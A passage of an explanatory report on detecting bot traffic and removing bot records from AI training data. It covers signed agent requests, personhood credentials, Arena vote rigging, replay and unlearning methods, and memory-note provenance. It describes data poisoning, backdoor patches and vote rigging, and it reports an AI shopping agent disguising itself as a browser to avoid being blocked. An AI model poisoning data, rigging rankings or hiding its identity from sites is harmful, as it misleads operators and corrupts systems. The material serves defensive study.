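Only someone who holds the private key can produce a signature that passes the check. A signature made for one shop fails at another, because the shop's domain is part of what the agent signed.

If the agent signs nothing more specific than the domain, however, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature to request other pages on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the protocol has no way to cancel it. The operator can only remove the matching public key from its domain and wait for websites to refresh their copies.

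A copied signature does little harm to a shop that leaves all signed sessions out of training, because the impostor's session would be left out too. It matters more if the shop trusts one agent's ratings or sign-ups enough to train on them, since a bot could then add false ones under that agent's name.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the request. If the address is on Google's domain, the website can reasonably attribute the request to Google. The signature does not show whether the agent is harmless or whose wishes it is carrying out. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new domain, which the protocol is not designed to prevent.

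A missing signature is even less informative. According to Meunier and Major, a website cannot learn from an unsigned request whether a person or a program sent it. That is nearly right while few agents sign, but it becomes less true as more do. If a website records 80,000 human sessions, none of them signed, and 20,000 agent sessions, the agents' share of unsigned sessions falls from 20% when no agents sign to zero when all of them do.

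| Agent sessions that carry a signature | Unsigned agent sessions | Agents' share of all unsigned sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20% |
| 10% | 18,000 | 18.4% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 1.2% |

An operator could treat unsigned sessions as human only if nearly all agents signed, and hostile bots have no reason to.

Signed sessions can still help an operator find agents that don't sign. They give the operator a steady supply of known agents, in addition to any it runs itself, on which to test its behavioural detector. But agents that sign may behave differently from agents that hide, so a detector could do well on this test and still miss the hidden ones.

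### Adoption

Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it that October. The group planned to send its main specifications for approval by April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, but Rijo reports that it did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The draft may still change.

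Large companies have started signing anyway, though often only part of their traffic:

- Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which visits pages when a user asks it to. It calls the system experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses and user-agent strings, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*.
- OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for companies that run agents, according to Rijo. Amazon uses one key for the whole service, so a website cannot tell its customers' agents apart by their signatures.
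- Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, and from a search crawler around 12 October 2026. It made no announcement. Jérôme Segura of the security company DataDome noticed the signatures, as Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports. Segura said that few of Meta's requests carried one and that websites still needed fingerprinting to find the rest.

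Websites can check signatures themselves or leave this to a company that handles their traffic, such as Cloudflare, DataDome or Akamai. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* says that the company's customers decide whether to allow, slow down or block a verified bot.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare has become a gatekeeper. An agent's operator must apply to join Cloudflare's list of trusted bots, follow Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic to stay on the list. This could shut small developers out of many websites. Gatekeeping is less of a problem for training data, because a learning system's operator who wants to exclude agents only has to recognise a signature and does not have to trust the signer.

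### Identifying the person behind an agent

Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. An agent that runs on remote computers creates the same problem for thousands of customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) calls such agents intermediaries that hide the user from the website.

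User-level filtering also becomes less reliable. If 1,000 people visit a shop through one agent without logging in, the shop is wrong whether it treats them as one very active user or as 1,000 strangers with no history.

In November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity system World ID, proposed four levels of identification:

| Level | What the website can connect |
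|---|---|
| Nothing | Requests from the same agent service |
| Session | Requests within one session |
| Account | One user's sessions over time |
| Unique | One person's activity, through an identifier that stays the same everywhere |

The account level would be enough for user-level filtering. The companies have given no timetable, and their paper mainly concerns agents hosted away from the user's device. It treats agents in a person's own browser separately (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Five of the seven agents in Wang and colleagues' fingerprinting study ran on the user's computer.

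*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an agent carry a signed credential in which a user names the agent and limits what it may do. The credential might show a shop that a customer had authorised an agent to spend up to $250 on earbuds, but not whether the customer would have been interested in any of the other pages the agent opened.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that websites welcome some bots and want to keep out some humans, so they should ask what a visitor is doing rather than whether it is human. That is sensible advice about whom to let in, but it does not settle whose records to train on.

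### How personhood credentials work

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are human. Its 32 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would check that each applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer. The check must include an offline step, such as appearing in person, because AI cannot pass for a human there. After that, the credential relies on cryptography that AI cannot break.

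The holder keeps the credential on a phone or computer. When a website asks for it, the device sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. The website also receives a pseudonym that works only there, made, for example, by scrambling a secret in the credential together with the website's name. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at a given website but unrelated pseudonyms at others, so a website can recognise a second registration without knowing who is registering. Even if the issuer and all the websites pooled their records, they should not be able to connect the pseudonyms.

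These properties matter to a learning system because accounts are otherwise easy to create. The operator can cap the number of records the system learns from each person, and a banned person cannot simply return under a new name. A bot's records also collect under one pseudonym, so user-level filtering can use its history.

### What a cap per person achieves

Suppose 1,000 people give a chatbot an average of four ratings each, and a script gives it four ratings from each of 10,000 free accounts. The script supplies 40,000 of the 44,000 ratings, or 91%. Now suppose the operator requires a credential and counts at most ten ratings per credential. If the script's owner can obtain only 20, the script supplies at most 200 of 4,200 ratings, or 4.8%.

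That is still more than its 2% share of the credentials, because the script uses its full allowance and most people do not. If bots hold c credentials with a cap of k records each, and N people contribute m records each on average, bots' share of the data is

ck / (ck + Nm)

A lower cap reduces this share but discards more records from the most active people. Accepting more issuers can increase the share, because each issuer limits only its own credentials. If the operator accepts three issuers, and the 20 people behind the script's credentials sign up with all of them, the script has 60 credentials and can supply 600 of 4,600 ratings, or 13%.

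A per-person cap works best where influence depends on the number of responses, as in a vote on a post. It protects less against narrow poisoning like that in the MIT-led experiment, which took only 100 poisoned examples. If each person could give ten ratings, an attacker would need only ten credentials to supply them. Counting only one rating per person on each subject would raise that to 100 credentials, but the operator would have to decide in advance what counts as one subject.

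### Lent credentials, excluded people and powerful issuers

A credential shows only that a person once enrolled. The holder can lend it, sell it or hand it to an AI agent, so the current user may not be the person who enrolled. Adler and colleagues propose expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has it. These measures should work well against theft. However, a willing seller can pass the check and then lend the credential out again, so the checks make renting credentials more expensive but don't prevent it.

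People can hand a credential to an agent without being dishonest. Adler and colleagues even see this as a way to deal with agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve, because a credential could show that a real person stands behind an agent. But a learning system would still receive ratings made by agents, though the cap would limit how many each could give. If 200 of the 1,000 people let agents use their full allowance of ten ratings, and the other 800 still give four each, agents supply 2,000 of 5,200 ratings, or 38%, even though every credential belongs to a real person.

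People without identity documents may be unable to enrol, and others will refuse to give biometric data. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, so that people can choose between, say, a government document, a biometric scan and the word of people who know them. More choice would let more people enrol, but it would also let each person obtain more credentials. Adoption is also low. World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly half of them verified in person, according to its chief product officer, quoted in Biometric Update. That total is about 0.5% of the world's population, so a system that learned only from these users would ignore almost everyone. An operator could instead keep records without a credential and give them less weight in training.

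Issuers would gain considerable power. One that refused to enrol a group of people could cut them off from websites that required its credential. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who do not exist, and the privacy protections would make these hard for a website to detect. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the need for checks on issuers. Competition between issuers helps people who have been refused, since they can apply elsewhere, but it does not stop an issuer from creating fake credentials.

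They also reply, more broadly, that the alternatives are worse. Email addresses and phone numbers are too easy to obtain in bulk, AI can solve CAPTCHAs, and identity checks reveal far more than a website needs to know. They expect that without something better, websites will resort to tracking people under their legal names. The comparison is fair, but the privacy they want relies on pseudonyms that differ between websites, so one forum cannot warn another about a credential that a bot has used. The "unique" level in Cloudflare's proposal would allow such warnings by using an identifier that stays the same everywhere, but it would also make people easier to track.

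### Amazon and Perplexity

Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and Perplexity has declined even the simpler step of naming its agent. The assistant in its Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser (Srinivasan, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, 2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

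Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It reasoned that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity itself, had "accessed" Amazon, using the assistant as their tool, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, called this the right conclusion. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

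The ruling concerned only the temporary ban and did not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation. The case continues in the lower court. ZwillGen expects an agent's design, including how much autonomy it has, to matter in later cases.

Even if the customer is legally the one who accesses the site, a shop should not treat the assistant's page views as the customer's own browsing.

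### Laws on disclosure

Some laws require bots to disclose themselves, but they were written with people in mind. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with "natural persons", and requires providers to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. California's bot law of 2018 forbids using a bot to mislead another person online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Article 50 does not obviously apply to an agent that loads product pages from a shop's server, because the agent is not interacting with a human being. It is more arguable that the Californian law applies, because a company can be a person in law. The Amazon appeal tested neither law. Meunier and Major list compliance with transparency rules among the reasons for an agent to sign its requests, but they name no rule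 that requires signing.

Developers who have no clear duty to identify their agents will weigh what they would gain by doing so against what they would lose. Perplexity had reason to expect that Amazon would block an assistant that identified itself. Developers would have much less reason to hide their agents from a shop that served identified agents normally and used their signatures only to keep their sessions out of its training data.

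## Removing known bot records: recomputed rankings and replayed training

An operator that has identified all bot accounts and listed their records can delete those records from its log within minutes. Whether the deletion also removes what the system learned from them depends on how the system turns records into scores or parameters.

### Chatbot Arena and the Bradley–Terry score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. A high rank is good publicity for a model's developer, so some people have a reason to cheat.

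Arena calculates scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Arena's *FAQ* compares to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each AI model has a score r, and the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 400-point lead wins ten times out of eleven. Arena's software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. If there are only two models, A and B, A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(A's wins ÷ B's wins).

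Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 60 prefer A. A leads by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. Bots then add 40 votes for B, which gives B 80 votes to A's 60 and puts A about 50 points behind. If Arena deletes the 40 votes and recalculates, A leads by about 70 points again. The repair is exact because Arena calculates each set of scores from the full list of votes, without using the previous scores.

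Recalculating also repairs the scores of models that the bots never voted on. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. For example, suppose models A and C have equal scores, and B beats C by 60 votes to 40. B is 70 points ahead of A, although nobody has compared the two. If bots cast 40 votes for C against B, B falls 50 points behind both C and A. Deleting those votes restores B's 70-point lead over both.

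### Which votes to delete

The calculation is exact only if Arena deletes the right votes. Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. They tested several defences, such as suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote and looking for accounts that voted unlike ordinary users. Each defence weakened some kinds of rigging, but none stopped every kind.

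One defence discarded votes against models that were strongly expected to win. At its strictest setting, it ignored any new vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The rigged model still rose by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the mildest setting. Such a filter also removes honest votes. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, it keeps every vote for A and deletes every vote for B, which makes A look better than it is.

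A few mistakes can affect the top of a ranking. The Decoder reports that researchers could change which model ranked first by removing 0.003% of the ratings, or three in 100,000. They chose those ratings for their effect, so the same number of random errors would probably change the ranking much less.

Arena already had some protection when the first studies of rigging appeared. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with the site's developers, lists Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The developers were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA. As of January 2025, they knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings.

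Arena has since added filters, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In September 2025 it began removing the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently across all votes and extended the removal of duplicate votes to its image and video rankings. The rankings changed very little after the January update. Arena did not publish how many votes it removed or how many came from bots, so the small change could mean there were few bad votes or the filters missed them.

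Arena can also recalculate scores using only votes cast from a chosen date. In July 2026 it did this for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, counting only votes from 1 July onwards. Outsiders can make similar calculations because Arena has published its ranking software and, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), releases a fraction of its data. They can delete suspicious votes from the public data and see how the ranking changes, but they cannot check the votes that Arena keeps private.

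### When each update depends on the last

Deleting votes would have been harder under Arena's original method. According to Min and colleagues, the site first used online Elo scores, which adjust two models' scores after each vote. Suppose A and B start level, and a vote can move each score by up to 32 points. A bot votes for B, and A loses 16 points. A person then votes for A. Because A is now rated below B, it gains 17.5 points instead of the 16 it would have gained from a level start. If the operator just gives A back the 16 points it lost, A ends up 1.5 points too high. To get the right score, the operator has to leave out the bot's vote and work through all the later votes again.

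Training a neural network poses the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Each update depends on the parameters that earlier updates produced, so a bot record from March affects how the network learns from a genuine record in April. The operator therefore cannot find the bot's contribution in the finished parameters and subtract it.

An operator who regularly retrains a system from scratch on its whole log only has to delete the bot records, and the next version will learn nothing from them. But retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive to do routinely, so developers usually continue from the existing parameters.

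The developer of a model trained on bot records could restore a checkpoint from before the bots arrived, but the model would also lose what it had since learned from good data, as with OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. Suppose a model learns from a million records a day for 30 days, and bots supply 1,000 records on the third day. Going back to the end of day two removes the effect of the 1,000 bot records, but also that of nearly 28 million genuine ones. Replay avoids this loss by starting from the old checkpoint and repeating the later training without the bot records.

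### What a training log has to record

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, since revised, tests whether replay can produce exactly the same model as training without the deleted records. The system divides the training data into microbatches, small groups of records that the computer processes together. One or more microbatches contribute to each update of the parameters. For every microbatch, the system writes a 32-byte entry in a log:

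| Recorded in each entry | Bytes | Use during replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the records' identifiers | 8 | Checks that the records and their order are right |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces the random choices made in training |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the step |
| Number of the update | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to the right update |
| Length of the microbatch | 2 | Checks its size |
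| End-of-update marker | 2 | Marks the point where the parameters change |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged entry |

A separate file lists the identifiers of all the records in order. To remove a bot's records, an operator would also need to know which account produced each record. Those identifiers can be sensitive, so Abdullah X suggests replacing them with protected pseudonyms.

Replay then has four steps:

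1. The operator finds the earliest update that used a record it wants to delete, and loads the latest checkpoint from before that update.
2. It makes a copy of the training data without the unwanted records.
3. It repeats the training with the same order, random seeds and learning rates. A dummy record with a weight of zero takes the place of each deleted one.
4. If all the records behind an update are gone, it skips that update.

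The dummy records keep every other record in its original microbatch. If each microbatch holds four records and the operator deletes the second record, closing the gap would pull the fifth into the first microbatch and shift all the later ones. The system also sums the errors in a microbatch rather than averaging them, since averaging would raise each remaining record's weight from a quarter to a third when one of four is deleted.

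Skipping empty updates matters because AdamW, the training method in these experiments, keeps running averages of earlier updates, so it can change the parameters even when a microbatch contains nothing to learn from.

### Identical results, and what they require

Abdullah X tested replay on three language models, the largest of which was a Pythia model with about 2.8 billion parameters. Each test compared replay with a separate training run that started from the same checkpoint and gave the unwanted records no weight. For the largest model, the test deleted 1,013 of 20,256 records, or 5%. Replay exactly reproduced every parameter and AdamW's running averages, which a system needs to continue learning. Replay was also exact for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, after 400 of its 4,000 examples were deleted, and for a smaller Pythia model in four patterns of deletion.

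The two runs shared most of their code, so a fault in that code could have affected both in the same way without showing up in the comparison. The tests also covered only further training of existing models, not their original training.

Replayed training gives an identical result only with the same software, type of hardware and number format. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and thousands of updates can amplify the difference. All the study's tests ran on a single graphics processor. Companies train large models on many processors, which makes the order of operations harder to reproduce. Cursor's Composer 2 has about 375 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The operator must also have kept the log from the start, because nobody can reconstruct the order and random seeds of an unrecorded run.

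An operator that only wants to remove bots does not need an identical result. In the tests with the smaller Pythia model, closing the gaps left by deleted records produced different parameters, but from the same genuine records. The main benefit of exact replay is that operators can check it, because a second run with the same inputs should produce the same model to the last bit. Any difference means there was a mistake.

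### Storage and time

The log takes up little space. For Pythia 2.8B, the entries and the list of identifiers came to 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of one 11.1-gigabyte checkpoint. The checkpoints take up much more space, and the operator also has to keep the training records. Abdullah X gives no total for the whole system.

The bigger drawback is time. Replaying the training of Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run, because the 5% of records to be deleted were scattered through the data and the first came almost at the beginning. If m unwanted records lie at random positions, they divide the training run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. The operator can keep only the stretch before the first unwanted record, so on average about m/(m + 1) of the training has to be repeated, even with a checkpoint right before that record.

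| Unwanted records at random positions | Share of training to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

Removing bot records takes less computation when they arrived in a recent burst. When the unwanted records made up 1% of the smaller Pythia model's data and all came late in training, replay covered 40.8% of the updates. If bots attacked only on the last day of a 30-day run, an operator with daily checkpoints would repeat about a thirtieth of the training. If bots arrive steadily from the first day, the operator has to repeat everything, and Google's data exclusions fail against them for much the same reason. Training that passes over the same data several times also requires a long replay. With five passes, every record appears in the first, so the operator has to repeat at least four fifths of the training.

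Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a hostile person, not a bot, corrupting small neural networks that control equipment on a power grid. One network learned to make a group of car chargers draw their full 500 kilowatts all the time. Restoring the checkpoint from just before the attack and replaying 50 rounds of training with clean data took two seconds and brought the average load back to its normal 27 kilowatts. The researchers' own method, which needs no old checkpoint, took 38 seconds.

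Replay was quick partly because training had stopped as soon as the attack ended. At the same speed, replaying the rest of the planned 3,000 rounds would have taken over a minute. Haider and colleagues also warn that operators often discover an attack weeks or months later. By then, the operators may have deleted the last clean checkpoint to save space, or the attacker may have tampered with it.

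### Approximate removal with an old checkpoint

If replay would take too long, the operator can estimate what the bot records did to the model and subtract the estimate. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, do this with a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted records. They train a copy of that checkpoint on those records alone and measure how far each parameter moves. Then they subtract the movement from the current model:

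new parameters = current parameters − α × (retrained checkpoint − old checkpoint)

The number α controls how much to subtract. Suppose one parameter was 2.0 in the old checkpoint and rises to 2.3 after training on the bot records. If its current value is 5.1 and α is 1, subtracting the 0.3 increase gives 4.8. The amount of computation depends on the number of bot records, not on how much training has happened since. The researchers can also add a similar correction computed from a sample of records they want to keep.

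The method was tested on models that had learned false information about well-known people and other real subjects. The table gives the share of questions about these subjects that each model answered correctly.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the false information | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| Trained on the false information | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Corrected with a checkpoint from just before that training | 64.0% | 47.8% |
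| Corrected with the same subtraction, but without an old checkpoint | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| Best of the other methods tested | 49.2% | 40.3% |

With the old checkpoint, the method recovered 96% of the accuracy Llama had lost and 84% of what OLMo had lost. Without it, the researchers had to measure the movement on the current model, which had already learned the false information, and almost nothing improved. Much older checkpoints still helped, and OLMo reached 45.7% with one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier in its training.

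The results were weaker when the model had to forget some invented authors and remember others. GPT-4o judged only 42% of OLMo's answers about the authors it was meant to forget to be closest to those of a model that had not been trained on them. OLMo's score on the authors it was meant to remember fell from 94% to 82%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false information is easier to remove with an old checkpoint because such information changes the parameters in a distinctive way.

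Bot records may often lack such a distinctive effect. If bots mostly click on products that are already popular, training on their clicks moves the parameters in much the same direction as training on people's clicks. Subtracting that movement would also remove some of what the system learned from people. Rezaei and colleagues tested models trained on text, so their results do not show how well the method works on clicks or ratings.

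The method can still work if the operator discovers the problem late. In another test, a small Llama model learned about the invented authors and then trained on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. A correction based on a checkpoint from before both steps left it knowing as little about the authors as a model that had never seen them. A checkpoint from between the two steps worked less well because it already contained the unwanted information. In each test, the researchers could compare the result with a clean model. An operator who needs this repair has no clean model and has to judge the result by other tests.

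### Deleting entries from an agent's memory

Some AI agents learn by writing notes to a stored memory and reading them in later conversations, without any change to their parameters. Deleting a note is easy, but the agent may already have used it to write other notes.

Suppose a shop's support agent keeps these notes:

- Note 12, from a customer: "The Alto headphones feel flimsy."
- Note 17, from a bot: "Three pairs of Altos broke within a week."
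- Note 31, the agent's own summary of notes 12 and 17: "Altos break easily. Recommend the Brio instead."

If the operator deletes only note 17, the agent keeps steering customers away from the Alto because of note 31. To find that note, the operator needs a record of where each note came from. The record should include the account, conversation and message behind the note, when it was written, and the version of the agent that wrote it. It should also list the other notes the agent had in view when writing it. If the agent edits notes, the operator needs the earlier versions too, since a bot may have caused the agent to overwrite something true.

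With this information, the operator can delete note 17, follow the links to note 31 and have the agent rewrite that summary from note 12 alone. The new version might say that one customer found the Alto flimsy. The operator then does the same for any notes based on note 31, from oldest to newest, and deletes those with no sources left. This is a small-scale replay in which only the affected notes have to be rewritten.

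The links will usually flag too many notes, because an agent may have ten notes in view and use only one. If 5% of notes are contaminated and the agent sees ten at random whenever it writes, about 40% of new notes will have at least one contaminated note among their possible sources. The operator can have the agent rewrite each of these without the contaminated notes, and keep the original if the content stays the same, rather than deleting them all. If the operator has also trained the agent's language model on its conversations, cleaning the memory does not repair the model's parameters.

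### Genuine records shaped by bots

An operator who deletes the bots' records and everything computed from them still has genuine records that the bots influenced, such as clicks on a product that people saw only because bots had promoted it. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a similar problem in robots and other systems that predict the results of their own actions. A wrong prediction can lead to a bad action, and what the system observes afterwards may affect its later learning.

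Suppose a shop has room for one pair of headphones at the top of its page. The Alto gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it there, and the Brio from 8%. After the shop has shown each to 1,000 people, bots push the Brio to the top for a week, and another 7,000 people see it.

| After deleting all the bots' clicks | Alto | Brio |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw it | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| People who clicked | 100 | 640 |
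| Clicks per person who saw it | 10% | 8% |

Every click in the table is genuine, but a system that ranks products by total clicks would still put the Brio first. Replaying its training without the bots' records would give the same result. If the shop also recorded which products it showed to each person, it could rank by clicks per view, which would put the Alto first again. This corrects for how often people saw each product, but not for effects the log doesn't record, such as reviews from people who bought the Brio that week.

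Arena is less exposed to this problem. A contaminated ranking may change how often the site picks a model, since the site can show leading models more often. But voters see the models' names only after voting, and Arena weights the votes to correct for how often it picks each pair. The genuine votes therefore remain good evidence after the bots' votes are removed.

Conversations are harder to correct because nobody knows what people would have written to a chatbot that bots had not influenced. Abdullah X's experiments avoided this problem by using fixed collections of text, which did not depend on what the model had learned. In a deployed system, exact replay produces the model that the remaining records would have trained, but it cannot undo the bots' influence on what people wrote in those records.

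An operator could discard everything logged between the bots' arrival and the repair, but after a long contamination that would lose as much genuine data as a rollback. It could also prepare by serving a small random share of users from an older model that it does not update. If 1% of a million daily sessions went to that model, a week of contamination would leave about 70,000 sessions that the contaminated model had not shaped, minus any that belonged to bots. These would suit a system that learns which products people like, but would be less useful for a model such as Composer, which must be trained on reactions to its own current behaviour.

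## Recovering when only some of the bot records have been found

An operator that replays its training without the known bot records gets the model that the remaining records would have produced. If some of those also came from bots, the new model learns from them again. What matters is the identified fraction, α:

α = bad records identified ÷ all bad records

For a website that screens sessions with a detector, α is the detector's catch rate. The operator can measure that rate on its own test agents, but not on bots it has never seen. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, suggest thoroughly checking a random part of the data to get a representative sample of the bad records. The check also gives a rough value for α. If a shop examines 2,000 of its million sessions and finds that bots made 20 of them, it probably has about 10,000 bot sessions, of which it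 has identified about 0.2%.

### When a few missed records matter

In the earlier example of votes on a post, bots that always approve cast one vote in ten and raised measured approval from 60% to 64%. If 100 such bots vote alongside 900 people and the operator deletes 80 of the bots' votes, measured approval falls to 560 in 920, or 60.9%. Deleting 80% of the bots' votes therefore removes nearly 80% of the error.

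Now suppose the 100 bots falsely tell a chatbot that the Alto headphones are waterproof, a subject no real customer mentions. After the operator deletes 80 of the bots' records, the other 20 still contain the claim, and nothing in the data contradicts it. If the model needs only a dozen examples to learn the claim, it will learn it again when retrained from scratch.

### Corrective unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain records. Much of the research began with privacy law, under which people can ask a company to delete their data. The company then knows exactly which records to remove, so retraining without them gives the right result, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation required. Goel and colleagues pointed out that a developer repairing a model after bad data rarely has a complete list. They called this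 problem *corrective unlearning*. They argued that approximating retraining with less computation cannot solve it, because retraining may fail when only the known bad records are removed.

Like nearly all researchers who study the problem, they planted the bad records themselves instead of using real bot traffic. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, and on the similar CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In one CIFAR-10 test, they put a tiny white patch in the corner of 500 photos and gave them all the same label. The trained model then put other pictures with the patch in that class. In another test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. They then gave several unlearning methods between 10% and 100% of the altered photos.

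Retraining without the identified photos did not reduce the patch's effect until the researchers had identified about 80% of the patched photos. Below that level, more than 100 patched photos remained in the data, and no ordinary photo had both a patch and a correct label to counteract them. With the cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as α rose.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the patch's effect when only 10% of the patched photos had been identified. SSD shrinks the parameters that are unusually important for the identified bad records compared with the rest of the data. All the patched photos share one pattern, so 50 of them can identify the same parameters as 500. But SSD did not help at all with the swapped cat and dog labels, which had affected many parameters slightly. In the patch test, it also lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on unaffected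 pictures by 8.9 percentage points.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced this damage. Its method estimates each parameter's importance with fewer extreme values. It starts with small changes and increases them until the model stops giving most of the identified records their false labels. The table shows averages over both photo collections. "Poison healed" is accuracy on patched pictures, as a percentage of what a model retrained without any poison would achieve.

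| Method | Poison healed, α from 10% to 100% | Accuracy lost on other pictures | Poison healed, one bad photo known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18% | None | 18% |
| Retraining without the known bad photos | 41% | None | 19% |
| SSD | 83% | 5.7 points | 18% |
| Potion | 94% | 1.4 points | 68% |

Potion was also faster than retraining, taking 11 seconds rather than 141 on CIFAR-10 with 500 patched photos. The result with one known photo is encouraging for an operator like the shop, which has identified only 0.2% of its bot sessions.

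However, Goel and colleagues assumed that the identified records were a random sample of all the bad ones, whereas a bot detector finds the bots that are easiest to recognise. If one owner runs both the clumsy and the careful bots to promote the same product, the clumsy bots' records may still show what to remove. If the careful bots belong to someone else and promote a different product, repairing the model with those records may leave the careful bots' effect in place. Checking a random part of the log avoids this problem only if the checkers can recognise careful bots.

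### Bad records that share a pattern

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains the differences between these tests by how much the bad records have in common, or their *regularity*. Randomly mislabelled photos have low regularity. If an operator misses a few, the model may get those photos wrong, but this hardly affects how it handles others. Patched photos have high regularity, so the model can relearn the patch from a few missed ones.

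Bots often resemble one another, so their records may well have high regularity. That makes incomplete retraining less effective, but it helps methods such as Potion, which look for a small set of responsible parameters. Choosing the wrong method can do serious harm. When Schoepf and colleagues tried Potion on random mislabelling, swapped classes and patches, the model's average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90% to 53%.

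Their own method, REM, is meant for all three kinds of bad data. It works in four steps:

1. It adds spare neurons to the trained network.
2. It removes the effect of the identified bad records from the original part of the network, which also damages that part's general accuracy.
3. It trains the enlarged network on all the data to restore accuracy, and sends every identified bad record through the same spare neurons. The aim is for these neurons to absorb the bad pattern, including what the undiscovered records teach.
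4. It deletes the spare neurons.

Models repaired with REM gave the correct label to 81% of the corrupted pictures, averaged over the three kinds of bad data and values of α from 10% to 100%. The average was 54% for retrained models and 35% for unrepaired ones. REM also kept accuracy on clean pictures at about 90%. The researchers tested it only on image classifiers.

### Is 80% a general threshold?

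Unlearning methods can fail to repair a model even when they are given every bad record. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025) concluded that these methods were not yet ready for practical use and offered little benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) also gave the methods all the poisoned records and found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack.

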